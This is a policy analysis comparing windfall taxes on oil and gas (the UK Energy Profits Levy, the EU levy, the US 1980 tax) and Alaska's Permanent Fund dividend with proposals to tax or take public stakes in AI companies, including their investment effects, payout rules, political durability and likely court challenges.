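| January 2023 to October 2024 | £75 | £85 |
| From November 2024 | £78 | £78 |

For two and a half years, the state paid a larger share of companies' investment than it took of their profits. In late 2022, a company that invested £100 risked £15 of its own money. If the project returned only £50, the company would have kept £17.50 after tax, a gain of £2.50 even though the project lost half the money invested. Since November 2024 the two shares have been equal, as they are under a neutral cash-flow tax, which Norway's system resembles.

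In the summer of 2022, the Oxford Smith School's *Implications of the Energy Profits* argued that the levy could have done more for the government's stated aims of supporting the economy, jobs and energy security. The New Economics Foundation's *The windfall tax was supposed to rein in fossil fuel profits* (2023) estimated that the potential tax relief had grown by £10.5 billion and forecast investment by only £3.4 billion, so most of the relief went to projects that companies had planned anyway. The think tank opposes more North Sea drilling, and both of its figures are forecasts. The comparison also can't show how far investment would have fallen if the government had imposed the levy without the relief. Still, about £3 of relief for each extra £1 of investment is a poor return, and high energy prices probably explain some of the extra investment.

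### Old losses and mergers

HMRC does not let companies use losses from before the levy to reduce it, but they can set old losses against the permanent taxes, and mergers have made this easier. For example, a North Sea company with £1 billion in old losses and no profits pays nothing, while one with £1 billion in profits and no losses pays £400 million in permanent taxes and £380 million in levy. If they merge and can use all the losses at once, they pay only the levy. The government's revenue falls from £780 million to £380 million, although the fields produce the same amount as before.

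Something like this has been happening since 2024, as several companies with large stocks of losses have combined with the North Sea businesses of major oil groups. Companies cannot set old losses against the levy, but they can use them to reduce the other taxes on their profits. The OBR expects the completed mergers to reduce revenue by a net £1.3 billion between 2026–27 and 2031–32. It also assumes that future mergers will release another fifth of the remaining losses, at a cost of £0.8 billion. Most of the cost falls in the early years because companies use the losses as soon as they can, and high prices in those years give them the most profit to set the losses against.

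### How much investment Britain lost

The industry's estimates of lost investment are large. In September 2024 the trade body Offshore Energies UK (2024) published a model in which the new government's plans for a tougher levy would cut investment over the following years from about £14 billion to £2 billion. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that keeping the levy could reduce investment by up to £15 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *UK Windfall Tax Threatens $20 Billion Investment in North Sea Oil* (Energy Market Price, 2025). Offshore Energies UK claimed in *Six months on* (2026) that replacing the levy with the planned revenue levy in early 2027 instead of 2030 would unlock £50 billion.

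All of these figures are predictions, and two of them come from a lobby whose members pay the tax. The 2024 model also predates the final terms of the reform, which HMRC's *Energy Profits Levy* (2024) set out eight weeks later. The gap between £12 billion of lost investment and £50 billion of investment to be gained suggests the estimates cover different periods or projects, so it would be a mistake to add them up or treat one as confirming another.

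HM Treasury assumed a much smaller fall in investment when it costed a tougher levy using forecasts from late 2023: an eighth in 2027 and 2028, and a quarter in 2029. The assumption wasn't independent, because it came from special advisers, who are ministers' political staff, and the policy belonged to the opposition. It isn't clear which way the advisers would have wanted to lean. A large fall in investment would have made the opposition's plan look damaging but also more lucrative, since companies that invest less deduct less and so pay more tax at first. A tax that is driving investment away can therefore bring in extra money for a few years, which makes it hard to judge a levy by its early receipts.

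North Sea output has been falling since the early 2000s, about two decades before the levy began, so part of the decline has nothing to do with the levy. The OBR, using projections by the industry's regulator, expects output to fall by around 10% a year from 2027 to 2031, or by 14% a year if companies open no new fields. After five years, that would leave 59% of the starting output with new fields and 47% without them. New fields, where a tax probably matters most, would therefore add about an eighth of the starting output by 2031, much less than the amount lost as existing fields age. These projections take the tax as given, so they don't show whether companies have already abandoned fields because of it.

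Oil and gas prices also fell after 2022, which would have made many projects less attractive even without a levy. Labour came to power in 2024 having pledged both to toughen the levy and to issue no new exploration licences, as noted in the IET's *Plans for tougher North Sea windfall tax will lead to 12bn loss*. A company that gave up exploring that year may have been responding to either pledge. Fields already under licence would give a cleaner test of the levy's effect, since a ban on new licences would not prevent investment there.

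Even then, a researcher couldn't compare similar wells facing different taxes, as Rao did, because the levy applies to every British producer at the same rate. Norway is the obvious foreign comparison, and a useful but imperfect one. It taxes oil profits at the same 78%, so the rate alone can't explain why companies would prefer it. Norway's fields may be better, but it also refunds the tax value of losses and has kept its combined rate stable, while Britain has raised the levy twice and repeatedly moved its end date.

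A company that spent £100 in 2021 deducted it at 40%, so it put in £60 of its own money. If the project returned £110 in 2023, tax at 75% left the company with £27.50. A company investing today deducts its spending at a generous 78%, but it has good reason to doubt that the rate on its future profits will stay the same. On this evidence, the levy has probably deterred some investment, more because of its changes than its current rate, but no one has shown convincingly how much.

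### Where AI differs from oil

The EU's experience with these levies is a warning for any government that wants to tax AI companies' profits but has few AI companies. The leading developers and chip designers are mostly American. If each EU government taxed only the profits these companies declare in its own country, most would be in Lithuania's position, with citizens who pay for a product and no local profits to tax. Taxing sales would avoid this problem, but it would also hit companies with no windfall.

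Revenue forecasts would probably also be worse for AI. The Joint Committee on Taxation overestimated revenue from the oil tax fivefold, even though oil has a single public price and decades of records, neither of which exists for AI. A law that promised spending based on such a forecast could face a shortfall like that of the American tax in 1987, when the government expected $52.5 billion and got $15 million.

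Britain's investment allowance would be an expensive model for an industry that already plans to invest heavily. Under the terms of late 2022, the extra 80% deduction at a 25% tax rate would be worth $14 billion on the $70 billion in commitments that Anthropic must meet within twelve months, if the company had enough profit to use it and the rules counted all of the spending as investment. Anthropic has already made those commitments, so the tax relief would bring no additional investment.

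Mergers could matter even more for AI than in the North Sea. The most profitable technology companies already work closely with the developers that have the largest losses, and a cloud company that bought a developer would want its tax losses as well as its models. American law limits how much of an acquired company's old losses a buyer can use each year. But the limit rises with the acquired company's value, so it would be loose for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

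Evidence on how producers respond to a tax is harder to apply to AI. Rao found that companies did not move production to lightly taxed wells, but an oil well cannot move, and its owner can only pump it faster, slower or not at all. Land, electricity and permits tie an AI developer to a data centre once it is running, but the developer can build the next one in another country. It can also move the rights to a model abroad without moving any equipment. An AI levy would therefore probably affect where companies build and where they declare their profits more than an oil levy would.

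Within a single country, though, a short levy might affect the use of existing models less than the American tax affected existing wells. Part of the response Rao measured may have come from operators waiting for the tax to end, since oil left in the ground can still be sold years later. Competitors would overtake a developer that held back a model for two years. The developer would usually do better to sell the model's services now and pay the tax, unless the tax took more than it earned on each sale.

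If a levy deterred investment, the damage would also show up sooner in AI than in oil and gas, because models go out of date so quickly. Even without any new fields, British oil and gas output would take between four and five years to halve, so a government that had deterred all new investment could go on collecting from the old fields for a long time. An AI developer that stopped investing might lose most of its customers within a year or two, and a levy on its profits would soon raise very little.

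## How public dividends are set and paid

Levies and shareholdings can both raise money for a public dividend. To pay one, a government also needs a fund or budget line to hold the money, a payout rule that limits yearly spending, a test of who is eligible, and a way to make the payments.

Alaska has paid a public dividend every year since 1982. The state collects royalties from oil companies and invests part of them in its Permanent Fund, now worth more than $89 billion. A payout rule lets the legislature spend about 5% of the fund's value each year, and in 2026 it used part of that money to pay each eligible resident $1,000. It added $200 because the war between the United States and Iran had pushed up oil revenue, KSTK (2026) reports. Recipients must have lived in Alaska for a full calendar year, and children receive their own payments. The state began paying nearly 600,000 people on 1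 October, according to The Cordova Times' *$1,200 PFDs coming beginning Oct. 1* (2026).

### Alaska's fund and its formula

Alaska received a windfall of nearly $900 million when oil production took off in the 1970s, and legislators quickly spent it (Jones and Marinescu, 2022, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*). In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties and some related income into the Permanent Fund. The state can invest this principal but cannot spend it without amending the constitution again. This restriction does not cover the fund's investment income.

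In 1980 the legislature decided to share some of that income with residents, paying more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the plan down for treating residents unequally, so the state has paid everyone the same amount from the start. It took the first dividend, $1,000 in 1982, from surplus oil revenue instead of the fund's income, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Historical Timeline of the Fund and APFC*. For later payments the law set a formula:

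> Dividend = 50% × 21% × fund's income over five years ÷ number of eligible residents

Since 21% of five years' income is about one average year's income, residents share roughly half of what the fund earns in a typical year. The Alaska Legislature's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018) exclude gains on assets the fund has not sold from the formula. A fund of AI shares that used this formula would pay nothing until the companies paid dividends or the fund sold shares, even if share prices rose tenfold.

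Averaging over five years softened the effect of bad years on the dividend. The fund lost money for the first time when the stock market fell in the early 2000s, yet the next dividend fell by less than 10%, to $1,850, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Dividend Dips but Continues to Roll In*. But a bad year also stays in the average for five years. The 2014 dividend of $1,884 was more than double that of 2013, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Alaska residents are paid a unique yearly dividend from state’s permanent fund* (2015), probably because the losses of the financial crisis had dropped out of the average.

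### The veto and the court ruling

In May 2016 Alaska's legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut this to $695.65 million, and legislators did not vote to override the veto. Each eligible resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,000.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment puts the fund's income into the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that this wording lets a law reserve income for dividends automatically, so that the governor could not veto it. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution generally forbids the legislature to earmark state revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted legislators and the governor to decide priorities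 every year. The court held that the 1976 exception covers money going into the fund but not income coming out. Without another amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

Legislators had approved the transfer every year since 1982, apparently to avoid a constitutional dispute. For more than three decades, the dividend depended on a yearly vote, although it looked automatic.

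### From a share of income to a share of value

In 2018 the state began using the fund's earnings to pay for government operations. The Alaska Legislature's *Conference CS for Senate Bill No. 26* (2018) limited the yearly draw to 5.25% of the fund's average market value over five years, and the rate fell to 5% in July 2021. The limit covers dividends and general spending together, according to the Alaska Department of Law's review of the bill. The bill did not divide the money between them, as KTOO reported in *Legislature’s plan to draw from permanent fund is silent on PFDs*, so legislators decide the split in each year's budget.

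In the first year they drew $2.7 billion and set aside about $1.1 billion of it, or 40%, for dividends. The share has since fallen. The fund was worth $65 billion in 2020 and more than $89 billion in 2026, which suggests a draw of roughly $4 billion in 2025. That year's dividend cost a little over $600 million, or about 15% of the draw.

| Year | Payment per person | What it included |
|---|---|---|
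| 2016 | $1,022 | formula amount, roughly halved by the veto |
| 2018 | $1,600 | first year of the percentage-of-value draw |
| 2020 | $992 | dividend only |
| 2022 | $3,284 | dividend of $2,622 and energy relief of $662 |
| 2024 | $1,702 | dividend and energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | dividend only |
| 2026 | $1,200 | dividend of $1,000 and energy relief of $200 |

The old formula remains in the statutes, but the legislature does not follow it. The formula would have paid about $3,800 in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Sabbatini reports in the Juneau Independent that the $1,000 actually paid was the lowest dividend since 1982, adjusted for inflation. The constitution protects the fund's capital, which has grown by more than a third since 2020. The regular dividend has barely moved over that time because it has no such protection.

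Alaskans have tried to change this. In April 2024 the state House rejected a constitutional amendment to guarantee dividends under a formula, the Juneau Empire reported. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins wants to amend the clause that governs the fund. In *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, Keithley (2026) argues that the amendment should reserve half of each year's draw for residents. Keithley campaigns for the dividend, but this proposal would pay about 29% less than the old formula over the nine years from 2028. Accepting less is sensible for recipients, because half of a $4 billion draw would pay each of them more than $3,000, about three times the recent dividend.

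### Effects on work

A common objection to public dividends is that people who receive money without working will work less. Jones and Marinescu tested this in Alaska, where nearly everyone receives the dividend, so they could not compare recipients with other residents. Instead, they built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states chosen to match Alaska's employment, industries, ages and education in the five years before the first dividend. For employment, these states included Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They estimated the dividend's effect as the gap between the real and synthetic Alaska from 1982 to 2014.

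The share of people aged 16 and over with a job was only 0.1 percentage points higher in the real Alaska. To judge how large a gap could arise by chance, the researchers repeated the exercise 1,836 times, pretending that other states had started a dividend or that it had started in another year. The gap was larger than Alaska's in 94% of these runs. But the share of people working part-time was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17%, and the effect was largest among married women.

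The margin of error for employment runs from a fall of 3.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so the study rules out a large fall in employment but not a modest one. Evidence from lottery winners would predict a fall of 1.7 points in Alaska. Jones and Marinescu think that residents' spending of the dividend created enough jobs to offset much of that. An earlier study by Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskans in different years and with families of different sizes, and found that larger dividends did reduce working hours. Both findings could be true, because comparing Alaskans with one another misses any jobs that the spending creates across the state.

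Alaskans' own reports are consistent with the dividend having a small effect on work. In a 2017 survey, 55% said it had no effect on work incentives and willingness to work, 21% reported a positive effect and 16% a negative one.

The offset might be weaker for a national AI dividend. Alaska's fund earns most of its income outside the state, so the dividend brings new spending into the local economy. A dividend funded by American AI companies would mostly move money from some Americans to others. The average Alaskan family in the study received about $3,900 a year, so the results are a reasonable guide to an AI dividend of $1,000 a person but a poor guide to a payment large enough to live on.

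### What AI could pay each person

The share levy in Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would create a fund of an estimated $7 trillion. A payout of 5% a year would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The stakes that companies have discussed giving voluntarily are far smaller. Axios gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion. A 5% payout would be $3 billion a year, or about $9 a person.

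| Source | Money available | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4825 fund of $7 trillion, 5% payout | $350 billion a year | about $1,030 a year |
| 2% of a $3 trillion company, 5% payout | $3 billion a year | about $9 a year |
| OpenAI's 5% offer at its November valuation, 5% payout | $3.1 billion a year | about $9 a year |
| 3% tax on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue at its late-2026 level | $3.2 billion a year | about $10 a year |
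| EU levy on fossil fuel companies, 2022 and 2023 | €28.7 billion in total | about €64, once |

Even a levy as large as Europe's, which covered a whole industry in two exceptional years, would pay for only one small cheque per resident. If the EU had invested the money instead and paid out 5% of it each year, each resident would receive about €3 a year. None of these sources would come close to funding a basic income. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, which would require an $82 trillion fund at a 5% payout.

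Alaska can pay a noticeable dividend because it has a large fund and few people. The fund holds about $120,000 per resident, while the Sanders fund would hold about $21,000 per American. Alaska's 2025 dividend was only $1,000 because legislators spent most of the money drawn from the fund on government services. If Congress divided the Sanders fund's payout in the same proportion, the AI dividend would be about $150 per person.

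The U.S. Senate bill only authorises lawmakers to appropriate the fund's 5% payout, so they would still have to vote for the spending. They could use the money for health care, education, housing and the environment as well as direct payments. The bill therefore sets a payout rule for the fund but no fixed dividend. Congress could make a stronger promise by approving the spending permanently, as it does for Social Security pensions. A later Congress would then have to pass a law to stop the payments, whereas under the bill as drafted it could stop them by not approving the spending.

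The money would also have to be available in cash, most likely from the companies' own dividends. Companies pay the same dividend on every share of a given class, so to pay $350 billion a year on the public's half, they would have to pay private owners $350 billion too, for a total of $700 billion a year.

### When AI share prices fall

AI share prices can fall quickly. Quartz reported that AI-linked stocks lost more than a trillion dollars in value the week news broke of the talks on government stakes. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service noted that American share prices were historically high relative to profits, and compared the AI boom with the railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom.

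How fast a fall reaches households depends on the payout rule. The Sanders bill would take 5% of the fund's average value over a single year. Alaska averages five years and leaves out the most recent one. Suppose a $7 trillion fund loses half its value at the start of year one and never recovers. Ignoring withdrawals and using round numbers, the two rules would pay:

| Year after the fall | One-year average | Alaska's rule | Alaska's rule, as share of the fund's current value |
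|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $1,000 | 10% |
| 2 | $500 | $1,000 | 10% |
| 3 | $500 | $900 | 9% |
| 4 | $500 | $800 | 8% |
| 5 | $500 | $700 | 7% |
| 6 | $500 | $600 | 6% |
| 7 | $500 | $500 | 5% |

Alaska's rule gives households six years to adjust to a fall, but the fund may have to spend up to a tenth of its remaining value in a year. A fund that could not sell shares would struggle to pay that much, since companies whose share prices have halved rarely raise their dividends. The one-year average protects the fund better but exposes households to nearly the whole fall at once. It also means that nobody would know the exact amount for a year until the year had ended.

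The fund's choice of assets matters more than the averaging. Alaska sold oil and bought a broad mix of investments, and Jones and Marinescu report that oil revenue fell from 12.2% of the fund's value in 1982 to 0.6% in 2016. The Sanders fund would consist of AI shares. If they fell, the public would bear half of the loss because it would own half of the companies, and people who relied on the payments would be affected. Bernie Sanders's Senate office argues that the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not, which is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

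An AI-only fund would act as insurance if AI took many people's jobs and made its owners rich, because the payments would rise just when displaced workers needed them. If AI disappointed, the payments would fall, possibly during a recession caused by that disappointment. A fund with broader investments would protect recipients better in a crash, but it would gain less if AI companies came to earn an unusually large share of the economy's income.

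### Cash now or a fund first

A government that taxes AI companies could pay the money out at once or save it. Suppose a tax raises $100 billion a year for ten years and then nothing. Paying it out immediately would give each American about $294 a year for those ten years. If the government instead invested the money and earned 4% a year above inflation, it would have about $1.2 trillion at the end. The fund could then pay out 4% a year, or about $141 a person, without losing purchasing power. It would take about 21 years of these payments to match the total people would have received in cash, so most children would gain from saving the money, but many pensioners would die before they did.

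The payout rate also has to match what the fund earns. At the same 4% return, a 5% payout would shrink the fund by about 1% a year. Alaska has faced this problem, and one bill in its legislature would lower the draw to 4.5%. Saving first also tests voters' patience, because they receive nothing while the fund grows. According to Fortune, supporters of Alaska's dividend saw it as a way to give residents a stake in the fund. Paying a small dividend from the start and saving the rest is a reasonable compromise if the source is large enough to make the dividend worth sending.

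### Paying in shares or computing credits

The state could also give people the shares themselves. The Sanders fund's holdings would come to about $21,000 per person, and owners would not depend on a yearly appropriation, which was the weakness of Alaska's dividend. A legislature can cut next year's dividend by leaving it out of the budget, but it could take back shares only by taking people's property. However, a single handout of shares would leave out anyone who arrived later, including children born the next year, unless the state held some back. Alaska's dividend reaches newborns without any special provision, and its 2014 recipients included 26 children born on the last qualifying day, according to HeraldNet's *Most Alaskans to get nearly $1,900 in oil money*.

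Sam Altman's "universal basic compute" would give people an allowance of AI tokens instead of money. If each person received 10 million tokens a month and the market price were $6 per million, the allowance would be worth $60. If competition cut the price to $1, the allowance would sell for only $10, although people could still do the same amount of work with it. A token allowance would therefore hold its value best if computing became scarce, which does not seem the most likely outcome after the price cuts of 2026. A dollar allowance would buy more tokens as the price fell.

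The credit's value would depend largely on whether people could sell their tokens. If they could sell freely, those who needed cash would sell to businesses, and the credit would become a cash dividend with extra costs. Developers might lose a full-price sale for every token a business bought this way, so they would have a reason to restrict resale. Without resale, the credit would be worth little to people who rarely use AI. The scheme's effects would also depend on who paid for the tokens. If developers donated them, the scheme would work like a tax paid in computing, which would cost little for a developer with spare capacity. If the government bought them, the public would be paying the AI companies for its own dividend.

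### Funding services

A public fund can also pay for services. Texas's Permanent Fund, which dates from 1845, distributed nearly $5 billion to schools for the 2026–27 school year, according to the findings in the Sanders bill. Keithley objects to using Alaska's dividend money for government services, because an equal cut in everyone's payment costs poorer families a larger share of their income. For a family of four, losing $1,000 each is 10% of an income of $40,000 and 1% of an income of $400,000. This is a strong argument against cutting a dividend to avoid taxing people with high incomes, but it is weaker when the money would pay for a service that poorer families use more, such as public schools.

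Services can also go to the people whom AI has harmed. If 10 million workers lost their jobs to AI, the Sanders fund's $350 billion would come to $35,000 for each of them, compared with $1,030 for each American. To target the money, officials would have to decide who had lost a job because of AI. But when the source is small, targeting still makes far more sense than a dividend. The $3 billion a year from a 2% stake could give every American $9, or pay to retrain 300,000 people at $10,000 each.

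## Which arrangements survive changes of government

Alaska has paid a dividend under every governor since 1982, but its legislators stopped following the formula that sets the dividend's size when they wanted the money for other things. A tax on AI companies or a public shareholding in them would face similar pressure from later governments.

How long an arrangement lasts depends partly on what happens if nobody acts. Supporters of a tax with an expiry date must pass a new law to keep it, whereas a tax without one continues until opponents can repeal it. An arrangement's survival also depends on who would lose money if it ended, how much it would cost to restore, and whether a court could strike it down.

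### Why one energy tax lapsed and another grew

When Congress passed its oil tax in 1980, it included a 33-month phase-out that could begin in January 1988 if the tax had raised about $227 billion by then, and had to begin by January 1991. Congress instead repealed the tax in a trade law that President Ronald Reagan signed in August 1988. Companies still had to do the paperwork, but the tax was raising almost nothing by then, so it had few defenders.

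The EU's levy on fossil fuel companies ended on schedule after 2023. Renewing it would have required a new regulation, and some national governments preferred to keep taxing windfall profits on their own. Enache's *Windfall Profits Taxes on Oil and Gas Should Be Left in the Past* lists Hungary, Spain and Czechia among them. The Czech finance minister planned to drop a 60% windfall tax a year early, but changed course in August 2024 because the revenue had not yet covered what the state had spent on the energy crisis. Spain's coalition government wanted to make its tax permanent and extended it by decree in December 2024, but parliament voted the decree down a month later. All three taxes have now ended.

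The war in Iran pushed energy prices up again in 2026, and on 3 April the finance ministers of Austria, Germany, Italy, Portugal and Spain asked the European Commission for a new windfall levy. Their letter, *Taxation of windfall profits* (Marterbauer, Klingbeil and colleagues, 2026), asked that the levy have "a solid legal basis" and reach the foreign profits of multinational oil companies more directly. The Commission left a windfall tax out of the measures it announced on 22 April (DW, *Will EU bring in a windfall tax on oil companies?*, 2026). The next day Benjamin Angel, its director of direct taxation, said the 2022 levy would be hard to repeat, partly because prices were much lower than in 2022 (Bloomberg Tax, *Middle East Conflict Complicates EU Energy Windfall Tax Push*, 2026).

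Poland joined the five countries in August. At a September meeting in Dublin, Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said that the Commission would not propose an EU-wide tax for now and that member states could introduce their own, according to News.at's *Übergewinnsteuer* (2026). Portugal's government had already approved a temporary tax on oil companies' 2026 profits above their average for the previous two years, but parliament had not yet debated it when ECO News' *Portugal and five other EU countries want ministers to discuss a common* (2026) appeared.

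The voting rules help explain why the six countries made so little progress. EU governments normally have to agree on taxes unanimously. In 2022 they used Article 122 of the EU treaty, an emergency procedure that needs only a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 governments representing at least 65% of the population. The six have about 55% of the population but would need at least nine more governments, and the Commission would have to make a proposal before a vote. A legal study reported in Euronews' *EU windfall tax on fossil fuel profits legally feasible, study finds* (2026) suggests the EU could avoid the unanimity rule by designing the levy around climate or energy goals instead of revenue.

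Britain's levy on North Sea profits has needed no such coalition. The OBR records how it changed:

| Announced | Governing party | Rate | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Conservative | 25% | December 2025 |
| November 2022 | Conservative | 35% | March 2028 |
| March 2024 | Conservative | 35% | March 2029 |
| October 2024 | Labour | 38% | March 2030 |

Each change was part of a Budget or similar statement, which a government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass alone. The expiry date even made extension attractive, because official forecasters assumed the levy would end on time, so every extra year counted as new revenue that a chancellor could use to pay for something else. The extension of March 2024, for example, was worth about £1.5 billion and came in a Budget that cut a payroll tax.

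The levy has outlasted four changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. Support from both main parties helped, since Labour had called for a windfall tax before the Conservatives introduced one. Enache reports that the government had discussed ending the levy early but backed away after the Iran war began. In October 2026 a new chancellor, John Healey, announced what Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) describes as a "new course on energy" focused on lower bills. The OBR's forecast for that Budget still included revenue from the levy.

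The Oil and Gas Revenue Levy, the planned successor to the UK's Energy Profits Levy, has no expiry date. The government published the draft law for technical consultation in July 2026, according to the Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce. A future government would have to pass a law to remove the levy. That might be easy in years of low prices, because the Treasury would lose no revenue, as when the United States repealed its oil windfall tax in 1988.

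Unlike these taxes, Australia's tax on mining profits ended because a new government abolished it. In 2010 Kevin Rudd's Labour government proposed a 40% tax on mining profits above a modest return, with the state bearing the same share of losses. This design was close to a Brown tax. Mining companies spent about A$22 million on advertisements against it, and Rudd lost the leadership within weeks. The next prime minister, Julia Gillard, negotiated a weaker tax with the largest miners. It began in July 2012 and raised about A$200 million in its first year, compared with an original forecast of A$3.7 billion. The conservative parties won the 2013 election after promising to repeal the tax, and repealed it in 2014.

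A tax seems more likely to survive a change of government if the budget depends on its revenue than if it is well designed. If Congress taxed AI developers' profits now, the tax might raise nothing for years, and a new government could abolish it without having to replace any revenue. Representative Casar's tax on revenue would raise money from the start, so it would be harder to abolish, although it targets economic rent less precisely.

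### Why governments sell their shares

Government shareholdings have no expiry date, and some have lasted for generations. In 1914 Britain bought 51% of the oil company that became BP, mainly to secure fuel for the navy. Governments of different parties kept roughly half the company for more than sixty years. In 1977 a Labour government sold 17% of the company under budget pressure after a loan from the International Monetary Fund. Conservative governments sold almost all the rest between 1979 and 1987.

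Governments are tempted to sell shareholdings because they can spend the proceeds now, while later governments lose the dividends. Selling a shareholding that pays a yearly dividend of 3% of its value brings in about 33 years of dividends at once. The British Treasury made selling more attractive in the 1980s by counting the proceeds as negative spending. A stake in an AI developer that pays no dividend would be even more tempting to sell, since the government would give up no current income.

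A sale at a fair price does not make the public poorer, as long as the government saves the money or pays off debt. But reversing the sale can be expensive. If the government sold a 5% stake in Anthropic for $87 billion and the company's value then tripled, buying the shares back would cost about $260 billion. The government also loses control over who owns the shares next. Within months of Britain's last large sale of BP shares in 1987, the Kuwaiti state's investment office had bought more than a fifth of the company. The British government then ordered it to cut its holding to 9.9%.

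The American government sold much faster. During the financial crisis it took large stakes in banks, carmakers and the insurer AIG to keep them from collapsing, and from the beginning it described itself as a reluctant owner that would sell as soon as it could. That policy did not change when President Obama succeeded President Bush, and the Treasury sold the last large stake, in the lender Ally Financial, in December 2014.

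| Company | Largest state holding | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| BP | over 50%, from 1914 | sold from 1977 to 1987, apart from a small remainder |
| Citigroup | about a third, 2009 | sold by December 2010, at a profit of about $12 billion |
| AIG | about 92%, 2011 | sold by December 2012, at a profit of about $23 billion |
| General Motors | about 61%, 2009 | sold by December 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion |
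| Royal Bank of Scotland (now NatWest) | about 84%, from 2009 | sold from 2015 to 2025, at a loss of about £10 billion |
| Equinor | 100%, from 1972 | sold about a third, kept 67% |

The Treasury could have waited for a better price for its General Motors shares, but critics were calling the company "Government Motors" and the administration wanted to end its ownership. By contrast, the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and still held a claim on most of their value more than fifteen years later. One likely reason is that they became very profitable. By 2019 they had paid the Treasury about $300 billion, after receiving about $190 billion in support, so giving up the claim would have reduced government revenue.

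Norway's stake in Equinor, formerly Statoil, also pays the state every year. A Labour government listed the company in 2001, and the state's holding fell to about 62% after a merger in 2007. Parliament wanted 67%, so the state bought shares until it reached that level in 2009. Governments of both left and right have kept it there since. But Norway is a poor test of whether governments can resist the temptation to sell, because it has a huge oil fund and rarely needs to raise cash.

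Sweden came closer than any of these countries to what Senator Sanders proposes. In 1976 its main trade union confederation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner under which larger companies would issue new shares worth 20% of their profits to union-run funds every year. The Social Democrats enacted a much weaker version in 1983. Companies paid a cash levy on high profits and a small payroll charge, and five funds used the money to buy shares. Tens of thousands of people marched against the funds in Stockholm that October. A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election and abolished them. Much of the money went to research foundations, and no political party has seriously tried to recreate the funds.

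The Swedish government did not return the shares to the companies, and Congress would find that difficult too. If a later Congress cancelled the half of its shares that the invented $900 billion company gave the government, the private owners' holding would double in value, from $450 billion to $900 billion. Many of those owners would have bought at the lower price after the levy and would receive a windfall at public expense, while people who sold between the levy and the cancellation would get nothing. A hostile Congress would therefore probably sell the shares on the market and spend the proceeds. The original owners would remain worse off, and the public would have no stake in the company's later earnings.

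### The court cases against the EU levy

Besides changes of government, a levy can face legal challenges. ExxonMobil sued the EU in 2022, arguing that it had no authority to impose its windfall tax because powers of taxation have traditionally belonged to national governments, according to Impakter. The refining company Klesch also sued, and cases brought by Varo Energy in Belgium and Vermilion Energy in Ireland reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. The central question in these cases is whether the EU can use an emergency procedure to create what looks very much like a tax, without the unanimous agreement that EU taxes normally require.

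In the DW article, Enache says the legal actions were still under way in April 2026. They had not stopped governments from collecting the levy, but if the companies won, governments might have to refund money they had already spent. Enache also objects that many of the 2022 taxes were retroactive, applying to profits that companies had largely earned before the law existed. Retroactivity is a legal weakness, even if it made the levy hard to avoid.

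Italy's Constitutional Court has ruled on two windfall taxes on energy companies. The first was a surcharge on their corporation tax, introduced in 2008 because oil prices were unusually high. The court struck it down in 2015 because it was a permanent tax on the companies' whole profits, while its justification was a temporary windfall. The ruling ended the tax only for the future, because refunds would have unbalanced the state budget. In 2024 the court reviewed Italy's 2022 energy levy and removed only one part of the calculation, which had counted fuel duties that companies paid to the state as part of the windfall.

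The American oil tax survived its main legal challenge. Producers argued that its exemption for some Alaskan oil violated the constitution's requirement that such taxes be uniform across the country, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the exemption in 1983.

### The likely case against the Sanders levy

The Congressional Research Service considers a constitutional challenge to S. 4825 possible if the bill becomes law. The challenge would probably rest on arguments about direct taxes and the taking of property.

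The American constitution requires Congress to divide any direct tax among the states by population, unless it is a tax on income. A tax on owning property is direct, and challengers would argue that taking half of a company's shares, whether or not it has earned anything, is a tax on property. Dividing the levy by population would be absurd, because Mississippi, with a little under 1% of Americans, would owe about $60 billion of a $7 trillion levy even if no large AI company had its headquarters there. If a court decided the levy was a direct tax, it would almost certainly strike it down.

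Supporters could answer that the levy is an excise, a tax on an activity, which Congress does not have to divide among the states by population. In 1911 the Supreme Court accepted a tax on corporations as an excise on doing business in that form, measured by their income. The federal government also taxed the issue of new shares for decades until 1965. That history supports the part of the bill that applies whenever a company issues more shares. It gives less support to the initial 50%, because the company issues those shares only to pay the tax.

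In its most recent decision on the subject, *Moore v. United States* (2024), the court upheld by seven votes to two a one-time tax on Americans who owned shares in foreign companies that had kept their profits abroad. But the majority relied on the companies having earned the income, and expressly left open whether Congress could tax wealth or unrealised gains. Four justices signalled that income has to be realised before Congress can tax it without dividing the tax among the states by population. A levy on developers that have never made a profit would be harder to defend in court than the tax in *Moore*.

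The other argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts have usually refused to treat taxes as takings, however high the rate. But taxes are normally paid in money, and this one must be paid in part-ownership of a particular company, with votes and board seats. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without paying for it. Challengers would argue that the same rule applies to shares.

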